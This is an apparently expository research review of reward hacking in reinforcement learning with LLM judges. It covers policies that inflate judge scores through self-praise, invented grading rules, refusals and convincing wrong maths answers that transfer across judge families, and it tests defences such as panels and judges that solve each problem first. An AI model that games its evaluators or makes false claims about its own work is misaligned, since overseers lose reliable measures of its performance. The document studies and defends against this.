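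In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed win rates as a remedy for reward hacking in image generation. They blamed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies trivial differences between almost equal pointwise scores. In their experiments, images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising. Replacing the scores with win rates within each group substantially reduced the problem.

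In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about creative writing. Their method compares each answer with one picked at random from the same group, so the judge doesn't have to compare every pair. They report steadier improvement and more resistance to reward hacking than with a reward model that scores each answer separately. However, their evidence for this comes from the scores of a separate evaluation model, and Liu and colleagues' policy also did well with judges that were not used to train it.

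These findings are compatible with the Arena-Hard result. A win rate keeps the direction of a judge's preference but discards its size, which helps when small scoring errors would otherwise get magnified. If the judge consistently prefers answers with an exploit, those answers still win their comparisons against answers without it, and training reinforces them.

Other evidence suggests that pairwise judgments can be easier to sway than pointwise scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers where a judge already preferred one and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. Across four open models used as judges, the preference flipped in an average of about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and 9% under pointwise scoring. In another test, both answers followed the user's formatting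 instructions equally well. The pointwise judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time. The pairwise judges were allowed to declare a tie but did so in only 2–7% of cases, so they usually picked a winner based on something irrelevant.

Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a benchmark more assertive, and those models rose sharply in the pairwise ranking. This shows that tone can distract a judge from the task even when it compares two answers side by side. But the researchers changed only the tone and trained no policy, so their figures can't be used to predict how well a learned exploit would transfer.

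Pairwise judging also has a weakness that pointwise scoring lacks. Both answers are in the same prompt, so text in one can affect how the judge reads the other. A pointwise judge that accepted the invented rules would overrate the policy's answer, but it would grade o3-mini's script in a separate call, against the user's real request. A pairwise judge that accepted them could apply them to both answers. A fixed, honest opponent therefore protects the comparison only if the judge still grades against the user's request.

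That doesn't make pointwise scoring safe, since the refusing policy learned its exploit from a pointwise judge. The experiment also doesn't show that the pairwise format caused the higher scores. The pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters, while the pointwise judge behind the published benchmark scores had 4 billion. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with an 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge, but they report no Arena-Hard scores for them. In addition, the pairwise policy was trained on the kind of judgment that the benchmark uses, so its exploit didn't have to generalize as far.

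The evidence comes from one policy, one size of judge and one benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the only benchmark judge. The researchers do not say how many of the policy's answers contain the exploit, and they print no example from creative writing, where the policy's score was highest. Because this policy attempts its tasks, some of its answers may be usable, and a few may be better than Llama-3.1-8B's answers before training. Checking this would require human ratings or, for the coding prompts, running the scripts.

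## Training judges whose exploits did not carry over

Liu and colleagues also trained policies against many other judges. Most of these policies got high scores from their training judge but low scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge. Comparing these runs with the successful ones helps show which training judges produce exploits that carry over. But Liu and colleagues report Arena-Hard scores only for the two successful Llama policies, so some of the other exploits might have worked on GPT-4.1.

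### Judges that score without reasoning

The non-reasoning judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which the researchers trained to output gpt-oss-120b's score directly. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Most policies eventually got the maximum reward of 9 from their training judge. The scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell, as the gold scores had in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment.

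Policies trained with a larger judge declined later and generally peaked higher, but every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end. In these runs, tracking a second judge's scores would have revealed the problem in time to save the version of the policy from its peak.

The researchers then tried a KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. This penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting model, and it is subtracted from the training objective. It grows as the policy's outputs become less like the starting model's, so it should discourage exploits if they differ enough from ordinary answers for the penalty to outweigh their reward. Weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking. Liu and colleagues write that policies reached high training rewards when the weight was above 0.01. A heavier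 penalty should make high rewards harder to reach, so they may have meant below 0.01.

A rough calculation suggests why the penalty is weak. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in 10,000 answers. A policy that always produces it must diverge from the starting model by at least ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The training formula averages the penalty over an answer's tokens, so in a 500-token answer this minimum is about 0.018 per token. Even with a weight of 0.1, the deduction is only about 0.002, while the advantages that reinforce an exploit are often around 1.

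Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found no benefit in constraining the policy to stay close to its starting model. They trained policies to write stories and rated the policies with their own gold-standard judge. When they made the constraint fifty times weaker, the policy's peak Elo rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the 14-billion-parameter judge harder to exploit by giving it rubrics. For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria based on the user's request and the general grading rules. The judge received this list both during its own training and while it graded the policy. The rubrics raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.878 to 0.897. For the original Qwen3-14B, which had not been trained as a judge, they raised agreement from 0.417 to 0.609. The policies still learned to exploit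 the trained judge. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, but the judge must still determine whether the answer contains it, and this judge had to do so without writing out any reasoning.

### Reasoning judges that also failed

Letting the judge reason was not enough either. When the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, it soon gave the policies higher rewards, but the policies showed only limited improvement when gpt-oss-120b judged them.

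To test whether distillation from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B judges with reinforcement learning alone. These judges were rewarded for matching gpt-oss-120b's scores but never saw its reasoning, so they had to develop their own. Policies trained against them showed the same reward hacking as policies trained against non-reasoning judges.

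The amount of reasoning mattered too. gpt-oss-120b can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the successful judges had learned from its high-effort reasoning. The researchers trained two more Qwen3-8B judges, one on its low-effort reasoning and one on its medium-effort reasoning. The low-effort judge wrote an average of 43 tokens before its score, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982.

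Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high training rewards faster but got lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained against the high-effort judge.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers kept only examples where gpt-oss-120b gave the same score as it had with high effort, so the judges did not learn from contradictory scores. However, this left the low-effort judge with fewer examples, 125,000 compared with about 165,000 for each of the others. The filter probably removed many of the hard cases, where brief reasoning leads to a different score, which may have weakened the low-effort judge further.

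Policies trained against a very small judge, a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model, still declined after peaking. They peaked higher and declined less severely than policies trained against the judge's non-reasoning counterpart.

The table covers the pointwise judges for which the researchers report exact agreement figures.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
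|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Peak, then collapse |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Similar collapse |
| 4B, reinforcement learning alone | 0.851 | Similar collapse |
| 8B, reinforcement learning alone | 0.860 | Similar collapse |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 0.799 | Worse than with medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 0.860 | Better, but below high effort |
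| 4B, distilled, high effort | 0.859 | Very high |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 0.893 | Very high |

### What agreement scores hide

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set did not predict how these training runs would end. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone had nearly equal agreement, at 0.859 and 0.860. Yet policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge scored very highly with gpt-oss-120b, while those trained against the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, and its policies also failed.

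The non-reasoning pairwise judge also led to severe reward hacking, even though it picked the same answer as gpt-oss-120b 90.0% of the time.

The agreement score itself helps explain this. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. Suppose that one of the 738 test answers contains an exploit and the judge overrates it by the full nine points. This adds 81/738, or about 0.11, to the average squared difference. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the disagreement expected by chance is about 12.5, so alpha falls by less than 0.01. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers would probably not be in the test set, but training could still make it common.

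Researchers had noticed the problem before LLM judges were widely used as training rewards. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and used it to score policies trained against the others. Under reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's success was 0.61, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

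One remedy is to test the judge on the kind of answers it will grade. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues for this because accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading when the policy writes differently. But when Wen and colleagues tested their reward models on answers from the policy's own starting model, the correlation hardly changed, at 0.65. This would make sense if the important errors are on answers that the policy learns to write only later. The judge would then need new tests as training goes on.

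Raychev and colleagues found that training a judge for longer could make it less effective for training policies. One of their reasoning judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300. But the gold-standard judge rated the policy trained with the 250-step version as stronger.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for adverts with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters and found that one answer broke the limit. The smaller o3-mini picked the same winner, but partly because the winning answer had a heading that described its adverts as under 100 characters. A judge that trusts such claims will do well on ordinary test answers, where they are often true. But a policy in training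 can learn to make false claims, and Liu and colleagues' two successful policies both praised their own answers.

Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a judge only for its verdicts encourages this kind of reasoning. They compared judges' reasons with those that human experts had written for the same pairs of answers. After reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, the judge gave 21% of the experts' reasons, down from 25%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the judge's reasons. When the reward also depended on matching the experts' reasons, the judge gave 37% of them. Both methods earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts during training, so the difference in reasoning could not be detected from that reward.

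The judges that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone also got a reward only for the final score, so their reasoning may have become a formality too. The researchers do not report the length or content of that reasoning, so this is only a possible explanation.

A harder fixed test may reveal some differences between judges that an easier one misses. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning, the judge that Wang and colleagues trained on verdicts alone scored 75.7%, compared with 82.0% for the one that also learned from the experts' reasons. The policy trained with the second judge also scored higher on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, with 69.1 compared with 62.0 for the policy trained with the first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a reward that is harder to game. They may be right, but the refusing policy scored even higher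 on the same prompts, so the benchmark score alone can't establish it.

### Inherited weaknesses or harder exploits

There are two plausible explanations for why the distilled judges' exploits carried over. A judge that learns to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, so text that fools the imitator tends to fool the original. Alternatively, a judge that is hard to fool may give no reward to simple exploits, so the policy succeeds only if it finds one that fools strong judges in general. If the first explanation is right, a benchmark judge unrelated to the training judge should resist the exploit. If the second is right, better training judges will produce exploits that work more widely.

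The clearest support for inheritance comes from two Qwen3-8B judges with the same agreement score of 0.860. One was trained on gpt-oss-120b's medium-effort reasoning and the other on its scores alone, and gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained against the first judge higher. The two judges had the same size and measured agreement, so neither can explain the difference. The rubric results are also consistent with inheritance, since the rubrics gave the judge gpt-oss-120b's criteria but not its way of applying them. The weaker Arena-Hard-V2 results of the policies that started from Qwen models are consistent with it too. If filtering left only exploits that fool any strong judge, those policies' exploits should have worked about as well on GPT-4.1 as the Llama policy's did.

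Filtering can also explain the results for the two 8-billion-parameter judges, if learning from scores alone left one of them with shallow reasoning and made it easier to fool. It also fits some results that inheritance explains less well. Larger non-reasoning judges took longer to fool, and Wang found in maths experiments that training fooled the larger judges in a model family less severely. The distilled 1.7-billion-parameter judge learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, yet the policies trained against it still declined. Inheritance can explain this only if the judge was too small to imitate the reasoning well. The Llama policies also fooled GPT-4.1, which none of the training judges had learned to imitate. Inheritance can explain that only if GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, both from OpenAI, share weaknesses.

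The runs with different reasoning effort don't show which of the two explanations is right. A judge that writes 982 tokens checks an answer more thoroughly than one that writes 43, and it also reproduces more of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Under either explanation, it should produce the policies with the highest gold scores.

Raychev and colleagues' main experiment provides better evidence, because their gold-standard judge does not reason. They trained this judge, a Qwen3-32B model, to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. They then used its verdicts to train smaller Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give the verdict directly, and others learned through reinforcement learning alone to reason first. Policies then trained on pairs of their own stories, with one of these smaller judges picking the better story in each pair.

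The reasoning judges agreed with the gold-standard judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two in three head-to-head comparisons. In five of the eight matched comparisons, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

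This reverses Liu and colleagues' result, in which the gold-standard judge reasoned and the training judges that did best had learned to reason in the same way. When the gold-standard judge gave its verdict directly, the training judges that also did so performed best, even though they were less accurate. Inheritance predicts that resembling the gold-standard judge helps, while filtering could explain the result only if the less accurate judges were harder to fool. Raychev and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it. When stories become unlike those in the training data, the judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from, which the gold-standard judge may share.

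Another model, Qwen3-235B, compared the best-rated stories from two of the matched settings. It chose the story from the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. So the advantage may exist mainly in the gold-standard judge's ratings, although 80 comparisons are too few to rule out a real difference in quality. Stories with high gold ratings could also be formulaic. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a policy trained against a non-reasoning judge began with the same line when the policy was at its peak gold rating.

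The experiment isn't a clean test of inheritance, because the two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold-standard judge had no written reasoning to distil, so all the reasoning judges learned from verdicts alone, a method that also failed for Liu and colleagues. The poor results might come from that method and have little to do with resemblance.

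Inheritance seems to explain better than filtering which policies scored well with gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't fully explain the success with GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues could test the two explanations by distilling a judge from an equally strong reasoning model made by another developer and scoring the resulting policy with gpt-oss-120b. The score should collapse, as it did with the non-reasoning judges, if inheritance is the explanation, and stay high if filtering is.

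## Wrong maths answers that judges from other families accept

Liu and colleagues had no ground-truth check, so they had to read their policy's answers to find out that the scores were false. The two judges that the policy fooled outside training also came from the same developer, OpenAI. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) addresses both problems by training a policy on school maths, where every problem has a known whole-number answer, and having judges from Meta and Google regrade its work. These judges accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training than before.

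### A model trained on its own verdicts

Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the training judge. It wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school maths word problems. Then, as the judge, it scored each answer separately from 0 to 1, given the problem but not the correct result. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.

Zhou trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair matched an answer the judge had accepted with one it had rejected, regardless of whether either was correct. If all four answers to a problem were wrong and the judge accepted two, the policy learned which wrong answers the judge accepts.

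Training was short, with at most 96 updates per round. Zhou then compared the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems with the correct answers. Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

That accuracy is very low for Qwen3-4B, which gets 93% of these problems right when it can work them out first. Zhou kept it low by turning off the policy's reasoning mode and letting it return only two fields, a final answer and a trace of the working. A model that fills in the answer first has to give a number before calculating anything, so the trace is mostly a justification for a guess.

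The judge had little room to calculate either, because its instructions asked for the score before the explanation and limited the whole output to 256 tokens. Yet the same instructions told it to solve the problem independently and to distrust any instructions inside the answer.

In a control, Zhou chose the pairs by true correctness instead of the judge's verdicts. The inflated acceptance did not appear, so the verdicts had caused it. But accuracy still rose by only 0.03, so the verdicts explain little of the flat accuracy. The policy could hardly have learned to solve more problems in this format with any reward.

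### How large the gap can get

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *t* the judge's true-positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and *f* its false-positive rate. The judge's acceptance rate is then *a·t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge accepts and what is right:

gap = (1 − *a*)·*f* − *a*·(1 − *t*)

The first term counts the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the right answers that it rejects. The judge overstates accuracy most when it accepts every answer, so that *f* and *t* are both 1. The gap then equals 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong.

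In Zhou's experiment, the gap grew from 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52 to 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, out of a possible 0.80. After training, the judge's true-positive rate was only 0.06 higher than its false-positive rate. The formula for acceptance then gives a false-positive rate of about 0.93 and a true-positive rate of about 0.99, so the judge was accepting nearly every answer, right or wrong.

The formula also shows how much the result depends on the answer format. If Qwen3-4B reasons first and gets 93% of the problems right, the gap cannot exceed 0.07, however easy the judge is to fool, so an effect of this size requires a policy that is often wrong.

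On harder problems, policies are often wrong even when they reason. Zhou had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, reason at length and write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems. Instead of training the model, Zhou picked the program that the judge, again the same model, rated highest and ran it against hidden tests. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.59 with the top-rated program of 16, although the true pass rate barely moved, from 0.27 to 0.29. A model from a different developer, judging its own answers to problems from the AIME mathematics competition, reached a gap of 0.35 in the same way.

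Training on a judge's verdicts can also work, at least for a while, when the policy can produce right answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and let it write out its solutions. The reward was based on the model's own probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the known answers.

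Training then continued far beyond that point. The reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty claims that the answer had to be correct. At 90% accuracy, the gap between reward and accuracy could have been no more than 0.10. That limit rises as accuracy falls, so high accuracy prevents a large gap only while training maintains it.

### Regrading with judges from other developers

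The simplest explanation for Zhou's result would be that Qwen3-4B had learned the quirks of one judge, itself. To test this, Zhou regraded the policy's answers with three other models that had not been used in the training.

| Judge | Developer | False-positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.77 |

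All three rates rose, so the exploit transfers to judges from other developers as well as to a larger model of the same family. Much of the problem existed before any training, though, when Gemma already accepted three in four of the policy's wrong answers. Llama's rate rose by only nine points, 17% of the largest possible increase.

Wang also found that exploits a policy had learned against Qwen2.5 judges fooled Llama-3.2-3B only some of the time. Wang showed Llama wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. When the policy had trained against the 3- or 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Llama's false-positive rate rose by 7% to 36% of the maximum possible increase. When it had trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the rate hardly rose or even fell. Wang's results aren't strictly comparable with Zhou's, because Zhou regraded all wrong answers and Wang regraded only those that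 had already fooled a judge. Some of the supposedly wrong answers from the runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge were actually correct, but Wang's software had misread them.

Wang prints one of the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B accepted as a judge. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but in the last line it writes 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41.

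Zhou also found 255 wrong answers after training that the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted, where they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, training had moved the policy from an answer that none of the judges accepted to one that all three did, even though only one of them had supplied the reward.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds and 256 test problems. Qwen3-4B regraded the answers from three of the runs.

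| Run | Gemma's acceptance rate | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.66 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 → 0.82 | 0.24 → 0.25 | not checked |
| 5 | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.24 → 0.24 | not checked |

Gemma learned to fool itself in three of the five runs. The other two had the same training and differed only by chance, so they serve as a comparison. Gemma's wrong answers became better at fooling Qwen3-4B in the two checked runs where Gemma had learned to fool itself, but not in the one checked run where it hadn't. So wrong answers become more convincing to an outside judge when the policy has found something that convinces its own judge, and not through DPO training alone.

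The answers in the three inflated runs had also become much longer. Between 40% and 44% of them hit the length limit, compared with 14% before training. An outside team could watch for this increase without knowing any correct answers, although long answers don't prove an exploit.

### A panel that must agree

A panel of judges from different developers would be hard to fool if their mistakes were unrelated, even if each could be fooled easily on its own. Zhou's panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B accepted an answer only if all three models did.

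If the three judges' mistakes were unrelated, the share of wrong answers the panel passed would be the product of their false-positive rates. Qwen3-4B's rate was about 0.65 before training and 0.90 after it, so the expected share was 0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76, or about 0.24, before training and 0.90 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 0.47, afterwards. The panel actually passed 0.44 before training and 0.55 after it. These figures come from the most favourable of three runs, and the average after training was 0.65.

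The judges' mistakes were about as closely related after training as before, even though the excess over the prediction shrank from 0.20 to 0.08. A unanimous panel can never pass more wrong answers than its strictest member, which was Llama, with a pass rate of 0.48 before training and 0.57 after. This limited the excess to 0.24 before training and 0.10 after, so it was close to its maximum both times. Adding Qwen and Gemma to Llama stopped only another 4% of the wrong answers before training and 2% after.

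Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the same dependence on a larger scale in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and estimated that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. When r is 0.21, the result never exceeds 4.8, however many judges are added. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

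### Why a voting rule does not help

Zhou explains the panel's failure with a simple model. Every answer has some degree of plausibility, and the more plausible it is, the more likely each judge is to accept it. Among equally plausible answers, the judges decide independently of each other.

Suppose half a policy's wrong answers look clumsy, and each of three judges accepts them with probability 0.3. The other half look convincing, and each judge accepts them with probability 0.9. Each judge then accepts 60% of the wrong answers overall. A panel that requires all three judges to accept an answer passes the average of 0.3³ and 0.9³, or about 38%. Multiplying the three overall rates gives 0.6³, or about 22%, which is too low because the answers that fool one judge are mostly the ones that fool the others.

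Training makes this worse by making more of the wrong answers convincing. If the policy learns to write only convincing wrong answers, the unanimous panel passes 0.9³, or 73%, of them, and a majority vote passes 97%.

Zhou proves that, under a wide class of voting rules, a panel's chance of accepting an answer rises with the answer's plausibility and approaches certainty wherever every judge's chance does. The rule must accept any answer that all the judges accept, and an extra vote in favour must never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Majority votes, unanimous panels and cut-offs on an average score all qualify. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because the judges accept correct answers for their plausibility too. The gap between the panel's true-positive and false-positive rates fell from 0.31 to 0.09 after training.

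The proof assumes that all the judges respond in the same direction to one kind of plausibility. Even then, a panel fails completely only if the policy can find wrong answers that every member is almost certain to accept. Zhou's policy had not reached that point, since Llama still rejected 43% of the wrong answers after training. The proof does not cover a judge that responds to something else, such as whether the answer matches its own solution.

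Voting also failed in two other experiments, neither of which used Zhou's set-up. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four judges from different model families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed under long training.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that judges also share the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers. They trained two models to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. Strict judges from four developers tended to reject the same right answers, especially about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve such answers in the training data. Training spread this error to questions that the judges never saw, and the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals of former countries that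 they had known before.

### Training against the panel

When a policy is trained on its own verdicts, its reward does not depend on whether Llama or Gemma accepts its answers, so Zhou also tried other judges in training. When Llama was the only training judge for the Qwen policy, the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was still about 0.40. With the unanimous panel as the training judge, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change.

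Zhou kept Qwen3-14B out of this training and used it as a check. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.56 to 0.85, compared with a rise from 0.57 to 0.77 after the policy had trained on its own verdicts alone. Making the training judge stricter had produced an exploit that worked better on a judge outside the panel, which fits the idea that a demanding judge filters out simple exploits. But Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel's members, so the result doesn't show how well the exploit would work on an unrelated judge.

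Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into 1% of the judge's prompts during training. Accuracy then declined only slightly under long training instead of collapsing, and it stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer. This worked better than adding three judges, probably because the policy could no longer count on a reward for an answer that only sounded right.

### Making the judge answer first

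The most effective defence that Zhou tested doesn't need known correct answers. The judge must first write down its own answer to the problem, and it accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. After training, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of the policy's wrong answers under this rule. When the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of them.

Both figures come from 128 test problems, about 90 of which the policy got wrong, so a rate of 0.012 means the judge accepted only one wrong answer. Stronger evidence comes from a test on all 1,319 problems, in which Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own. The false-positive rate was again about 0.01, and the judge still accepted 97% of the right answers. The method also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, whose false-positive rate fell to 0.035.

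A judge that solves each problem itself and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07 for Qwen3-4B on these problems. The rate should be even lower, because the judge's rare mistakes seldom matched the policy's. The observed rate of 0.719 is about ten times that limit, so the judge that was told to recompute can't have been working independently of the answer it was shown.

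*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of LLM judges, found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to easy maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. In a test with 20 judgments, it did so 14 times with an ordinary prompt and 6 times when told to solve the problem first. When it solved the problem first, its solution often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. It failed only 3 times when it solved the problem in a separate call and was then shown that solution.

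Zhou attributes the improvement to having the judge commit to an answer before it uses the policy's, but the rule for accepting answers also changed. The judge that was told to recompute could still give any score, while the judge that answered first had to reject any answer that didn't match its own. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The method also works as a training reward. When Zhou repeated the original training with the matching verdict in place of the judge's score, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The inflation also disappeared in all three repeated runs with the Gemma policy, where Qwen3-4B solved the problems as the judge. Accuracy stayed flat in the Qwen runs, and it barely changed even when Zhou rewarded true correctness, because the answer format limits what the policy can do.

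### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The protection from answering first depends on whether the judge can solve the task. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.23, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) saw the same limit with a much stronger judge. They had experts grade 1,200 answers, mostly to difficult finance questions, and asked GPT-4o to pick the correct answer from pairs, with its own answer as a reference. GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong. Replacing its own answer with one written by an expert restored much of the agreement.

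A wrong reference does more harm when something is optimizing against it. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had a model write 96 short programs over twelve rounds, starting each new round from the two best programs of the previous one. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

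| Task | Judge scores the program directly | Judge solves the task first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

Each cell shows two runs. On the first task, the judge's own solution was correct, and the problem disappeared. On the second, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly written durations. In one run, the search ended with programs that had close to perfect scores but passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution.

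As an easy precaution, Gozel suggests having the judge solve a few of the tasks beforehand and checking its answers. In such a test, Claude Opus 4.8 failed the durations task in all three attempts and solved the intervals task only once in three, so the perfect result for intervals in the table may be partly luck. If the judge had compared answers against a wrong solution, the result could have been the same as for durations. The evidence covers four small programming tasks, two of which were too easy to produce any errors, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders.

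Developers don't seem to have adopted the method. Gozel found that it could apply to 24 of the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation packages, but none of the 24 used it. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the answer already in view, similar to the one under which Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

### Answers that can be matched

Matching is easy for GSM8K because each answer is a single number, and it is nearly as easy for short factual answers. Instead of using a judge, Yue and Vance rewarded models for giving the answer that most samples from the untrained model agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. On new questions, models trained this way did as well on average as models trained with the answer key.

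Programs are harder to compare, because two correct ones can look quite different. One has to run both on the same inputs and compare the results, or ask the judge whether they are equivalent, which brings back some of the original weakness.

Li and colleagues told the Arena-Hard judge to write its own solution first, which resembles Zhou's remedy. But they didn't require the winning answer to match that solution, and it is this requirement that makes a wrong answer fail.

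Essays and advice have no result to match, since two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric, or to tests that a program can run, before it sees the answer. This would stop a policy from inventing the standard by which the judge grades it, as both of Liu and colleagues' successful policies did. But the judge would still have to decide whether the answer meets the rubric, and Zhou has not tested how easily a policy could fool it at that step.

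## A question-answering model that gained on a benchmark it never trained on

*When the Judge Gets Played*, a blog post by Su (2026), describes how Qwen3-4B learned to get wrong answers past GPT-4o, even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt every time. Such a judge should be much harder to fool than the ones Zhou's policy fooled, which had no correct answers to compare its work with. Qwen3-4B's score also rose on SimpleQA, a benchmark whose questions it had never trained on.

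Su found the exploit by accident while trying to train reasoning models to decline questions that have no answer. Su was comparing four mixes of rewards on each of four starting models, in sixteen GRPO runs. In one mix, every training question came from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions that mostly require facts from two Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and graded it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The reward was 1 for a correct grade and 0 for the other two.

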